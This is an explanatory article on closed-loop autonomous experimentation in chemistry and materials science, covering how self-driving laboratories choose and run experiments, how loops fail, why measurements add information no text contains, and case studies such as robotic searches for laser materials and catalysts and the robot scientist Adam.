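# Closed-loop autonomous experimentation as a source of knowledge that no text contains

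## What is closed-loop autonomous experimentation?

Closed-loop autonomous experimentation is laboratory research in which software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one, without a person deciding each step. Researchers use it mostly in chemistry, materials science and biology. They set a goal, such as a higher yield or a more stable material, and limits on what the machines may do. The series of experiments is called a campaign, and each pass through the loop is called a round.

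An experiment on removing dye from water shows the whole cycle. In *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot used ordinary instruments to break down Safranine T, a red dye, by the electro-Fenton process, which uses an electric current to help generate reactive molecules that attack the dye. In each round, the robot ran the treatment and an instrument measured how much light passed through the liquid. The software then added the measurement to its data, refitted a statistical model and picked the next settings from more than 200 million possible combinations. Over 15 rounds, the share of light passing through rose from 82% to 99.7%. Dye concentration is proportional to the negative logarithm of that share (the Beer–Lambert law), so the final liquid held roughly 1.5% as much dye as the liquid that let 82% of the light through (log 0.997 / log 0.82 ≈ 0.015).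 *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) applies the same kind of loop to the simpler task of mixing colours, to compare ways of choosing the next recipe.

A language model works from a corpus, the recorded human text and data it was trained on or can look up. A measurement might provide information the corpus lacks, because it comes from the material itself when the instrument reads it, and nobody may have tried the combination being tested before. One dye problem has 200 million possible combinations, and people can have tried and recorded only a tiny fraction of them.

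### The steps of the loop and how each can fail

King, who built two early robot scientists, Adam and Eve, lists the steps of the cycle in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) and warns that the link between any two steps can fail.

The loop begins with a representation of current knowledge, which includes a list of the variables the machines can change, the permitted range of each, the results so far, and a model that fits those results. Every later step depends on this list. If humidity in the room affects the product but isn't listed as a variable, its effect will look like noise or like the effect of something else. The goal must also be represented, often by a stand-in for what people want. For example, a team may optimise an electrolyte when it wants a better battery. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of laboratory robots and the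 software that directs them, recommends testing the final application separately in such cases.

Next the software selects an experiment. Many systems use Bayesian optimisation. The model predicts a result for each untried recipe and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A scoring rule weighs the two, so the software sometimes chooses a promising recipe and sometimes a poorly understood one. According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), loops fail more often because the software keeps choosing experiments the machines cannot carry out than because the scoring rule is poor. Examples include mixtures that separate, gels that set too early and liquids that clog the dispenser.

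The software must then translate its choice into a protocol, a sequence of commands for particular machines. Ordinary checks catch malformed commands but miss a protocol that runs without errors and makes no sense as an experiment. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on liquid-handling robots, treats this as one of two main ways to spoil a run silently. Chen and colleagues give examples of plans that look reasonable in writing but fail in the lab, such as one with a stirring speed that splashes the sample or a heating rate that decomposes an intermediate product.

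The machines then execute the protocol, but what they do may differ from what the software ordered. Xu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a pipette is told to deliver 200 microlitres. Half the time it delivers 200 and half the time 188, and the reaction works only at 200. A model given only the command will correctly learn that the recipe works half the time. But it cannot tell whether the chemistry or the pipette causes the variation, and its estimate will not carry over to a laboratory with a different pipette. Weighing each dose would reveal the cause. In real experiments cited by the review, air-displacement pipettes could not accurately transfer liquids with viscosities above 100 centipoise (water is about 1). The experimenters used software to tune how fast the pipettes drew up and released the liquid, which brought errors within 5% for viscosities up to 1,275 centipoise,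 at least on the pipettes they tested.

*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) separates explicit failures, in which a device reports an error or drops out, from implicit ones, in which it keeps working but its readings are no longer valid. For example, if an incubator's carbon dioxide sensor drifts, the display still shows the set value while the real level in the chamber moves away from it, and every culture inside grows under conditions that differ from the record. An explicit failure holds up the queue, but an implicit one is more dangerous because it can spoil weeks of runs before anybody notices.

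Analysis turns the raw signal into a statement about the sample. A blank result is hard to interpret because the reaction may not work, or the robot may have failed to transfer the reagent. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a software agent screened oxidants using liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, and flagged failed transfers during the run. A separate analysis of the signal peaks reproduced the agent's ranking of the oxidants, which is some evidence that its flags and readings were sound.

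Finally, the software updates its model, and earlier mistakes begin to compound. If a run fails undetected, its result is recorded as an ordinary number and influences later choices. Filtering does not fully solve this. Xu and colleagues show that if runs with high readings are more likely to pass the quality check, the average of the accepted runs will overstate the true value. Scoring every failed run as zero creates a different problem, because the model then can't distinguish recipes that perform badly from recipes that are hard for the robot to make. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping every attempt in the record, labeled with what happened to it.

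### Automation, self-driving laboratories and AI scientists

"Autonomous laboratory" can refer to quite different arrangements. One is plain automation, in which a robot may fill thousands of wells overnight, but a person wrote the list of experiments beforehand and the results don't change it.

A self-driving laboratory joins robotic equipment to software that selects experiments, runs them and learns from the results. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts as automated instruments, AI to design the experiments, and orchestration software to coordinate the machines and manage the data. The loop is closed if a different early result would have changed any later experiment. Having robots doesn't guarantee this, and they aren't required. If an optimiser chooses each recipe based on earlier results and a technician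 does all the bench work, the loop is still closed, though it runs slowly.

An AI scientist plans tests and interprets their results, and it also proposes the hypotheses being tested. It is now usually built on language models, and either machines or people may do the bench work. King uses the name more narrowly, for systems that combine substantial parts of the cycle, including running the experiments. He puts language-model systems that rely on people for the physical work in a related class.

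This difference changes which experiment comes next. A laboratory searching for the best yield chooses conditions where the yield may be high, while one testing two rival explanations chooses conditions where they predict different results, even if, as Xu and colleagues point out, the expected performance there is only modest. A pure optimisation campaign can therefore find an excellent recipe without explaining why it works.

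### Degrees of autonomy

Several groups have proposed numbered levels of autonomy for laboratories, some of them modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, but they rate the same laboratory differently. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, use five levels and put the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, at the fourth, "high autonomy". *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts it at level 5, full autonomy. King's scale runs from 0 to 5 and reserves the top level for systems that identify important problems on their own. His level 3, in which a system works within a question and a range of experiments that people fixed in advance, seems the nearest match for the A-Lab. The ratings differ partly because of disagreement about how much people did, but more because the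 scales define the top level differently.

Xu and colleagues prefer to ask four questions: who sets the scientific goal, who chooses the next experiment, who handles the samples and recovers from faults, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. This seems better than using a single number, because the answers can differ within one laboratory. In the dye campaign, people set the goal, an optimiser chose the settings and robot arms handled the samples. Little interpretation was needed, because the light reading was itself the quantity to improve. In the oxidant screen, researchers approved the campaign and its limits, and the agent ordered the measurements and read the results within those limits. The agent could send requests to the laboratory's software but could not control the instrument directly.

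Sample handling is the easiest part to underrate. Wu and colleagues observe that many current systems rely on near-perfect automation, with robot arms following hard-coded paths between objects in exact positions. They tested three faults, a transfer that stops halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial, and had people fix each one by steering the arm remotely with a three-dimensional mouse. Software can handle some faults without a person. The platform in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) restarts a campaign by itself after a passing fault such as a sensor time-out, but if the same fault occurs twice in a row, work stops until a person steps in. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the term "dark laboratories" for facilities that aim to operate continuously and deal with faults as they arise. Improving fault handling depends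 on examples of failure, which are scarce. *LabRobFail* (2026) used a simulator to help produce more than 20,000 robot trajectories covering errors of perception, grasping, motion, logic and safety.

Claims of autonomy based on hours of unattended running leave out the people who built the apparatus, wrote the protocols and confirmed the results by hand. For the highest level of autonomy, *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) requires more than a convincing plan. The system must demonstrate that it can act, use feedback, recover from faults and stay within constraints. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* advises against the highest level for national facilities that many research groups share, where a failure is expensive and each group brings a different experiment.

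### A short history

Chen and colleagues trace closed-loop optimisation of chromatography and reaction conditions to the 1970s and 1980s, and *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* cites L. R. Parker's 1978 thesis at the University of Houston on computer-assisted optimisation in analytical chemistry. These early loops used simplex search, which *Algorithms for the self-optimisation of chemical reactions* (Clayton, Manson and colleagues, 2019) explains in detail. With two variables, say temperature and time, the search starts from three experiments, which form a triangle on a map of the possible conditions. It drops the corner with the worst result and, in the simplest move, flips the triangle over the opposite side to find a new point to test. Repeating this moves the triangle towards better conditions without any theory of the reaction, though the search may settle on conditions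 that are better than those nearby but not the best overall. By King's account, Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to have an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. Adam, a machine that King and his collaborators described in a 2009 paper, formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran the experiments to test them. King calls his machine the first to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) was less sure, holding that one could argue that even the best automated systems, though useful as assistants, had "yet to 'discover'".

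King credits Adam's successor, Eve, a drug-screening system he and his colleagues described in 2015, with the basic design of the self-driving laboratory. The simplex loops had already used each result to choose the next experiment, so his claim depends on how much robotics and machine learning a system needs to count as a self-driving laboratory. Purpose-built platforms spread through chemistry and materials science over the following years. The A-Lab and Coscientist appeared in 2023, and Coscientist used the language model GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments and control hardware. Papers from 2026 describe Robin and Co-Scientist, which generate biomedical hypotheses but lack a fully automated physical loop of their own. The dye-removal system, from the same year, combines newer and older methods, using language-model agents to plan the work and a Bayesian optimiser to pick the settings.

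## What can an experiment show that no text contains?

A question needs an experiment only when existing records can't answer it. Even if nobody has stated the answer, it may follow from stated facts that nobody has put together, or lie in recorded data that nobody has analysed.

### From stated facts to unmeasured ones

Any chemistry handbook lists the boiling point of ethanol as about 78 °C, so a system that gets it wrong needs a better search.

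The best-known example of a conclusion that nobody had drawn is Don Swanson's 1986 link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood stops flowing to the fingers, typically in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a tool for this kind of search, describes how Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, found a few reports that Raynaud's patients had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red blood cells. He then looked for articles about those properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes a parallel link, in which platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, clump too readily in Raynaud's patients and an ingredient of fish oil reduces the clumping.

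Both halves of the argument were in print, but the two groups of researchers did not know of each other's work, and no article belonged to both literatures. Swanson called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge". He found a link between magnesium and migraine in the same way (Bekhuis, 2006, *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*).

Patterns in recorded data can also go unnoticed for years. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College in Pennsylvania published a study of old laboratory notebooks. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, they compiled nearly 4,000 reactions that one laboratory had run over a decade, many of them failures. The chemists had been trying to grow crystals containing vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic component. The team described each reaction by nearly 300 properties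 and trained a support vector machine, a program that fits a boundary between successes and failures. When they tested new combinations of ingredients, the conditions the model recommended produced crystals in 89% of cases, against 78% for the conditions the researchers chose themselves. ChemistryViews adds that the model did no worse when the new organic ingredients were less structurally similar to those in its training data.

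To find out what the model had learned, the team turned it into a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no choices. Polarizability, which describes how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's charge, mattered in a way the chemists had not expected from experience. They formed three new hypotheses, each about a different group of ingredients. The evidence for all three had been in the notebooks for years. The dispute over an AI system's claimed discovery of the ART enzymes also concerns a pattern in data that already existed.

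Fish oil and Raynaud's also illustrate how an experiment can supply facts that no text contained. Swanson's reasoning gave grounds to hope that fish oil would help, but not the size of the effect or which patients would benefit. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which. The experimenters cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, cooling no longer set off an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil and 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. With groups this small, one or two patients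 could have changed the result, but the trial did estimate the size of the effect and indicate which patients benefited.

The best settings in the dye-removal campaign and the reactions that the A-Lab recorded were also unmeasured before the experiments. Such facts are usually narrower than the claims people build on them. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that a self-driving laboratory's result supports the claim that a target was made or improved under specified conditions. It takes more evidence to show that the product is new to science or to establish a general mechanism.

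### How much information a measurement adds

Information theory makes the difference between reading and measuring exact. Let W be the unknown state of the world that a question is about, and let C be the corpus. The mutual information I(W; C) is the average amount by which reading C reduces uncertainty about W. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Now let f(C) be anything that a machine computes from the corpus, such as a summary, a trained model or a million pages of fresh argument. The data-processing inequality is:

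I(W; f(C)) ≤ I(W; C)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. There are two ways to add up what C and f(C) together reveal about W, depending on which one the reader sees first, and both must give the same total:

I(W; C) + I(W; f(C) | C) = I(W; f(C)) + I(W; C | f(C))

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who already knows C learns nothing more about W from f(C), so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(W; f(C)) is at most I(W; C). Random choices made during the computation do not raise this limit, because they carry no information about W.

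A measurement S differs because its value depends directly on W. Together, the corpus C and the measurement provide I(W; C) + I(W; S | C) of information about W, where the second term is what the measurement adds. That term is positive whenever the result gives information about something the corpus leaves uncertain.

Suppose a chemist thinks it equally likely that an additive speeds up a reaction or does nothing. Her uncertainty is one bit. She has a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time in either case. Whichever result she gets, the odds move to 90:10, and the uncertainty that remains is

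−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The test therefore removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty on average, which is called its expected information gain. If she asked a hundred language models to reread the result and debate it, they would still have no more than 0.53 bits about the additive. Running the test again independently adds another 0.21 bits on average, less than the first run because she is already fairly sure. The two runs agree 82% of the time, which raises the probability of the favoured hypothesis to about 99%. The rest of the time they conflict and put her back at even odds. If both runs used the same faulty pipette, their errors would tend to coincide, and the second run would usually add less.

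Li and colleagues use the inequality to explain why language models often deteriorate when they train on their own output. They describe a model that judged whether other models' answers met a user's requirements, which it had to infer. It trained repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts, and its acceptance rate fell with every iteration until it rejected nearly everything, even though the answers had not changed. Each round of criticism looked plausible on its own. The example comes from unfinished work and is given without numbers, but one would expect this kind of drift when nothing outside the loop corrects it.

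### What better reasoning can do without new data

The inequality limits information, but a result can be useful without containing new information in this technical sense. Swanson's link added no bits to what the two literatures already contained, yet it gave doctors an idea for a treatment. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace this gap between information and usefulness to standard information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would see every consequence of the corpus at once, while real readers, human or machine, miss most of them.

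Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules of chess fit on a page and the learning algorithm is simple to describe, so by the standard measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet it became better than any human player. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, and recognisable objects appear that move and collide in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules forward and ignore the objects, but a limited observer does better by learning how the objects behave, even though they appear nowhere in the rules.

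This also helps with a difficulty in Li and colleagues' account, which counts proof checkers and software tests as outside signals, alongside physical environments. A programmer can write a proof checker from the rules in a logic textbook, so its verdicts contain no new information for a reader who can work out everything the textbook implies. A proof checker is valuable because it does work that the model would otherwise do badly or not at all, whereas a thermometer gives the temperature of the flask, which no amount of work on the textbook would produce.

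Reasoning from the corpus can answer many questions, but no amount of it can show whether the additive works if the corpus would read exactly the same either way.

In chemistry it can be hard to say whether a question has reached that limit. The published equations of quantum mechanics determine, in principle, how the additive behaves, so a reader with unlimited computing power might be able to calculate the answer. Nobody can do this exactly for a real flask of reagents, and the calculation would also need facts that no one has written down, such as which impurities the flask contains. Some experiments stand in for a calculation that is too difficult to do, and faster computers may make those unnecessary. Others supply facts about particular materials and equipment, which people will still have to measure however good computers become.

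Reading alone also rarely settles a question in practice, because it produces too many candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* returned to Swanson's problem and ranked everything that the literature linked indirectly to Raynaud's. Fish oil, the candidate Swanson had picked out, came 1,025th when the ranking counted shared connections and 1,512th under a more elaborate score. Magnesium ranked higher as a candidate for migraine, at 166th and 458th. Someone working down the Raynaud's list would have met more than a thousand other ideas before reaching fish oil, with no way of telling from the list which of them were true. Bekhuis notes that the method in general produces hypotheses that still have to be tested, for example in a clinical trial, even after an expert has reviewed the links.

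### The written record is skewed

A skewed record is worse in one respect than a record with a gap, because it can make a reader confident of something false rather than leave them uncertain.

One source of skew is that chemists rarely publish failures. Alexander Norquist, whose notebooks supplied the data for the 2016 study, estimated in an account published by Haverford College that a paper describing five compounds might rest on a hundred reactions, with the other 95 left out. Those 95 show where the workable conditions end. In their retrospective *After the Paper*, Schrier and Norquist note that a model trained on reactions that nearly all succeed cannot learn to predict failure. The 2016 result is consistent with this, but it doesn't measure how much the failures helped, because the study compared its model with chemists and not with a second model trained only on the successes.

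People's habits skew the record further. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied which amines chemists choose for making a family of crystalline metal oxides. Amines are organic molecules containing nitrogen, and different ones lead to different crystal structures, so a chemist looking for new structures has reason to try many. A public database held 5,010 structures of this family, made with 415 amines. Seventy of the amines, or 17%, appeared in 79% of the structures.

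To test whether the popular amines work better, Jia and colleagues took 55 commercially available amines with similar prices: 27 popular ones, 16 unpopular ones and 12 that were not in the database. They ran about ten experiments with each, 548 in total, picking the acidity and the quantity of amine at random. At least one good crystal formed with 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and with 21 of the 28 others (75%). A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, but the experiments showed no sign of the advantage for popular amines that a reader of the database would have had good reason to expect.

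Reaction conditions showed the same pattern. The group's own notebooks recorded 557 reactions that three students ran over three years. Nearly all used a pH of 8, following a published recipe, but the random experiments succeeded over a wide range of pH.

Jia and colleagues then measured how the skew affects machine learning. They trained some models on 467 reactions from the notebooks, including failures, and others on 370 of the random reactions. Both sets of reactions covered the same 37 amines, so only the choice of conditions differed. They tested the models on 110 new reactions using 11 amines that neither set contained.

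| | Best model trained on people's choices | Best model trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Successful reactions it identified | 46% | 85% |

The two models disagreed about 23 of the test reactions. The model trained on people's choices predicted that all 23 would fail, the other predicted that all 23 would succeed, and 16 succeeded.

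The comparison somewhat favours the random data, because the experimenters also chose the test conditions at random. In a follow-up experiment with more mixed results, the team ran 100 further reactions that one model predicted would succeed and the other predicted would fail. For two amines, each model predicted some successes that the other did not, and the model trained on people's choices did better, with 16 successes in 20 reactions against 12 in 20. For six other amines, only the model trained on random data predicted successes that the other did not, and at least one reaction succeeded for each amine. Training on chemists' habitual choices had thus produced a model that was reliable over a smaller range of reactions. Schrier and Norquist claim only that random choice is better than relying on people, not that it is the best way to gather data.

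Collecting more published reactions may not solve the problem. *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* tested models trained on more than 10,000 carefully selected published examples of the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a standard way of joining two carbon-based fragments. The models could not usefully predict the best conditions, even when the only choices were the solvent and the base. As the title suggests, such models may learn which conditions chemists like to use.

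### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), specialists in learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning), argue from limits of this kind that AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. Developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. Human data also by definition lacks new theorems and scientific breakthroughs. A system that imitates people can therefore become competent, but Silver and Sutton think it probably cannot become superhuman in many important fields.

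Developers often train a system on expert ratings, and an expert may rate a proposed experiment before anyone has run it. The system then cannot learn to prefer a good experiment that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton therefore also argue for "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. As an illustration, they imagine one system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by spirits, and another trained on thought from 300 years ago, which would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas, and Silver and Sutton expect that machines will need to do the same.

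Silver and Sutton's strongest evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go. But in these fields the rules already determine the answers, and neither program measured anything. They show how far a system can get beyond imitation by computing, the kind of gain Finzi and colleagues describe. Their successes are weaker evidence about chemistry, where each trial uses up reagents and hours and no program can verify the result with certainty. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this type never moved from simulations to open-ended problems in the real world.

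"Experience" in their essay covers both computing and measuring. They suggest that a system looking for a stronger material could take its reward from a materials simulator. A simulator is built from existing theory and data, so by the data-processing inequality it can't add information about the material beyond what those contain. A machine that pulls a sample until it breaks can add new information because it measures the material itself.

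People still choose the goals, the instruments and the search space, so one could object that a system's experience is never wholly its own. Silver and Sutton partly answer this objection for goals. They propose that a user would state a broad aim, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward by combining signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's later feedback would correct the combination. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that their essay does not explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict. This is fair, though Silver and Sutton offer the scheme only as a sketch.

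A system's instruments limit what it can discover, and running more trials does not remove that limit. In the dye-removal campaign, the software's only data was how much light passed through the liquid. If the treatment had turned the dye into a colourless but toxic product, the reading would have been just as good, and more trials would not have revealed the problem unless somebody had thought to measure toxicity.

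The objection looks strongest when applied to the search space, and the work of Jia and colleagues is a good test of it. Even their random experiments followed human decisions. The researchers used amines that suppliers sold, set upper and lower bounds on physical grounds, and made conditions near the published recipe the most likely to come up. The experiments still showed that neglected amines work about as well as popular ones, which the database had given no reason to expect. In the notation used earlier, people choose which measurement S to take, and this limits how much new information it can bring, but they neither know nor decide the result in advance.

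The objection therefore doesn't refute Silver and Sutton's main point, but it does reveal a risk for closed loops. A system that learned from the written record may also use that record to choose its experiments. The model trained on the Haverford notebooks wrongly predicted failure for more than half of the 41 test reactions that succeeded, and the researchers discovered these errors only because they ran the reactions anyway. If the model had chosen the experiments and picked only those it expected to succeed, nobody would have run the reactions it wrongly rejected, and no results would have corrected it.

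## How do robotic laboratories choose experiments, and what have they found?

Some laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which scores a possible experiment higher when the model's prediction for it is more uncertain. This lowers the risk that the loop never tests the model's wrong predictions. Other laboratories use logic to generate hypotheses about how something works, then run experiments that could produce evidence against them.

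### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next experiment

The statistical model of the reaction, which *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* calls a surrogate function, is often a Gaussian process. It predicts similar results for similar conditions. Suppose it initially predicts a yield of 50% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the first experiment gives 61%. For an untried condition similar enough that the model assumes a correlation of 0.95 between the two yields, the prediction rises to 50 + 0.95 × 11, or about 60%, and the standard deviation shrinks to 10 × √(1 − 0.95²), or about 3. For a very different condition, with a correlation of 0.2, the prediction rises only to about 52% and the standard deviation stays close to 10.

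The scoring rule is called an acquisition function, and the laboratory runs the condition with the highest score. One widely used score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which a condition would beat the best result so far, counting every result that falls short as zero. If the model predicts a mean of μ with a standard deviation of σ, and the best result so far is f*, then

EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f*) / σ

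Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is also the chance that the condition beats the record. The derivation starts by writing the unknown result as μ + σt, where t follows the standard bell curve. The result beats the record when t is greater than −z, and the improvement is then (μ − f*) + σt. Averaging the two parts of this sum over all values of t, counting each as zero when the result falls short of the record, gives the formula's two terms.

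Suppose the best yield so far is 61% and two conditions are available:

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 60% | 52% |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 10 |
| z | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Chance of beating 61% | 31% | 18% |
| Expected improvement | −1 × 0.309 + 2 × 0.352 ≈ 0.4 | −9 × 0.184 + 10 × 0.266 ≈ 1.0 |

The laboratory runs B, even though A has the higher predicted yield and is more likely to set a record. If A did beat the record, it would do so by about 1.3 points on average, compared with about 5.5 for B. If B then yields 66%, the new record is so far above A's likely range that A's score drops below 0.001. If B yields 50%, the model's predictions of poor yields under similar conditions become less uncertain, and the search moves to other conditions.

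This protection depends on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the model gave B a standard deviation of 2 instead of 10, B's score would be about a millionth of a point, and the laboratory would almost certainly never run B. An overconfident optimiser can therefore rule out reactions that work, as the model trained on the Haverford notebooks did.

Chemists often want several things at once, such as a fast reaction and a pure product. They can combine the goals into one number, but this fixes the trade-off before the search starts. Or they can look for the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on every goal. The software can measure progress by hypervolume, which for two goals is an area on a graph. If one recipe gives a yield of 60% and a purity of 80%, and another gives 70% and 50%, together they cover an area of 60 × 80 + 10 × 50 = 5,300. A new recipe with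 a yield of 65% and a purity of 70% sets no record on either measure, but it raises the area to 5,400.

*Harnessing Selectivity in CO2 Hydrogenation*, a review of catalysts that convert carbon dioxide into useful chemicals, notes that catalyst designers have succeeded with genetic algorithms, active learning and even random search, as well as with Bayesian optimisation. The A-Lab uses a form of active learning. A success with Bayesian optimisation therefore doesn't show that the method was necessary.

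### Searches for lasers, light emitters and catalysts

Felix Strieth-Kalthoff, Han Hao and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to look for organic gain materials, carbon-based substances that amplify light in a laser. These could make lasers cheaper and more flexible. The team searched among molecules that robots could assemble from catalogues of smaller fragments. Planning software in the cloud chose which molecules to make, and laboratories in different parts of the world made and measured them, each on its own schedule.

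*Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023), a preprint that *Science* published in revised form in 2024, reports that five laboratories working together found 21 new materials that matched or exceeded the state of the art. The team then made a larger quantity of material and tested it in a thin film, where it amplified light as well as the best materials of its class. This test matters because the robots had measured the molecules in a simpler setting than a working device.

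The University of Toronto compares the 21 materials found in a two-month campaign with the 10 to 20 candidates the field had produced over the previous few decades. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser, because the campaign also had robots, five cooperating laboratories and a fixed target, any of which might have raised the count. A direct test would use the same robots for the same number of syntheses, with molecules chosen at random.

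People have also used robots to find laser materials while choosing the molecules themselves. *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery* describes a project in which researchers designed 252 candidates, used quantum-mechanical calculations to narrow them to 51, and had robots make and measure about 15 a day. Two of the 51 looked especially promising as emitters of near-infrared light, a range in which efficient organic emitters are rare. The two projects had different targets, so their success rates are not comparable, but the second shows that robots can greatly speed up a search even when people choose every experiment.

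*La Agente Óptima* repeats the laser search on a computer. A software agent used the original fragment catalogues to work out how the pieces join, then ran a closed-loop search in which a calculation that needs little computing power replaced synthesis and measurement. Such a search can suggest molecules worth making, but a laboratory has to make and measure them to find out how well they amplify light.

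PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University (NC State), both makes materials and measures them. Researchers used it to look for brighter nanoplatelets (sheet-like crystals a few billionths of a metre thick) made without lead or other heavy metals. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (May 2026), the researchers chose the ingredients and the goal, and the software varied the amounts, the temperature and the reaction time. Each recipe ran in a tiny droplet moving through a tube, and instruments measured the light the droplet gave off. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and found what NC State calls the best nanoplatelets of their class.

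NC State gives no figure for the gain in brightness and names no earlier material as a baseline. It compares PoLARIS with people, who it says can take years to discover a handful of promising materials. This is a comparison of speed and gives little indication of how much better the new nanoplatelets are.

NC State also says that PoLARIS searched billions of possible recipes. Numbers like this depend on how finely one divides each setting. Six settings with 40 steps each give about 4 billion combinations, but 20 steps each would give 64 million for the same chemistry. A search of 120 experiments can work in such a space only because neighbouring recipes tend to have similar brightness, so each measurement is informative about many recipes that nobody runs.

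A second NC State laboratory, Flex-Cat, works on catalysts for hydroformylation, a reaction that makes ingredients for plastics, solvents and surfactants. Flex-Cat used a rhodium catalyst to turn propylene into two aldehydes made of the same atoms, one a straight chain and the other branched. Manufacturers may want either. The balance between them depends on the reaction conditions and on the ligand, a molecule attached to the rhodium that changes how the metal behaves.

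The search space combined 16 phosphorus-based ligands with a range of reaction conditions. Such a space is harder to optimise over than one made up only of continuous variables, because there is no halfway point between two ligands. The reactors ran side by side on plates, which limited the combinations the software could choose together. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (June 2026) reports that Flex-Cat ran 680 experiments in three campaigns. One was to find the branched product, one the straight product, and one ligands that could favour either when the conditions changed.

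Flex-Cat found combinations that raised the turnover frequency, the rate at which each unit of catalyst makes product, more than 2.5-fold. It also widened the range of available product ratios and found ligands that switch between the two products. The researchers repeated the top candidates in 20-millilitre reactors, ten times the original volume, which is some evidence that the results do not depend on the miniature equipment. NC State doesn't say what the 2.5-fold gain is measured against. A gain of that size over the first few recipes in a campaign would be much less remarkable than one over a catalyst that factories already use.

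The switchable ligands are perhaps the more interesting result. Flex-Cat found the switching behaviour because people had made it the goal of a campaign. Optimising only for the branched product would have given no reason to test whether a ligand could also make the straight one.

### How Adam linked genes to enzymes

Adam, the robot scientist that King and his colleagues built, searched for unidentified genes rather than the best value of some quantity. Biochemists knew that yeast carries out certain reactions and so must have enzymes, the proteins that speed up those reactions, but nobody had established which genes encode the enzymes.

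*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains how Adam generated its hypotheses. The software searched its logical model of yeast metabolism for enzymes without an assigned gene. For each one, it looked up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms. It then searched the yeast genome for genes that would make similar proteins, and each match became a hypothesis. For example, Adam proposed that YER152C, a yeast gene of unknown function, encodes 2-aminoadipate transaminase, an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine.

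This kind of inference, which logicians call abduction, starts from known facts and rules and proposes another fact that would fit them. Unlike a deduction, it can be wrong even if everything it starts from is true. In this case, the inference can fail because genes with similar sequences sometimes have different functions.

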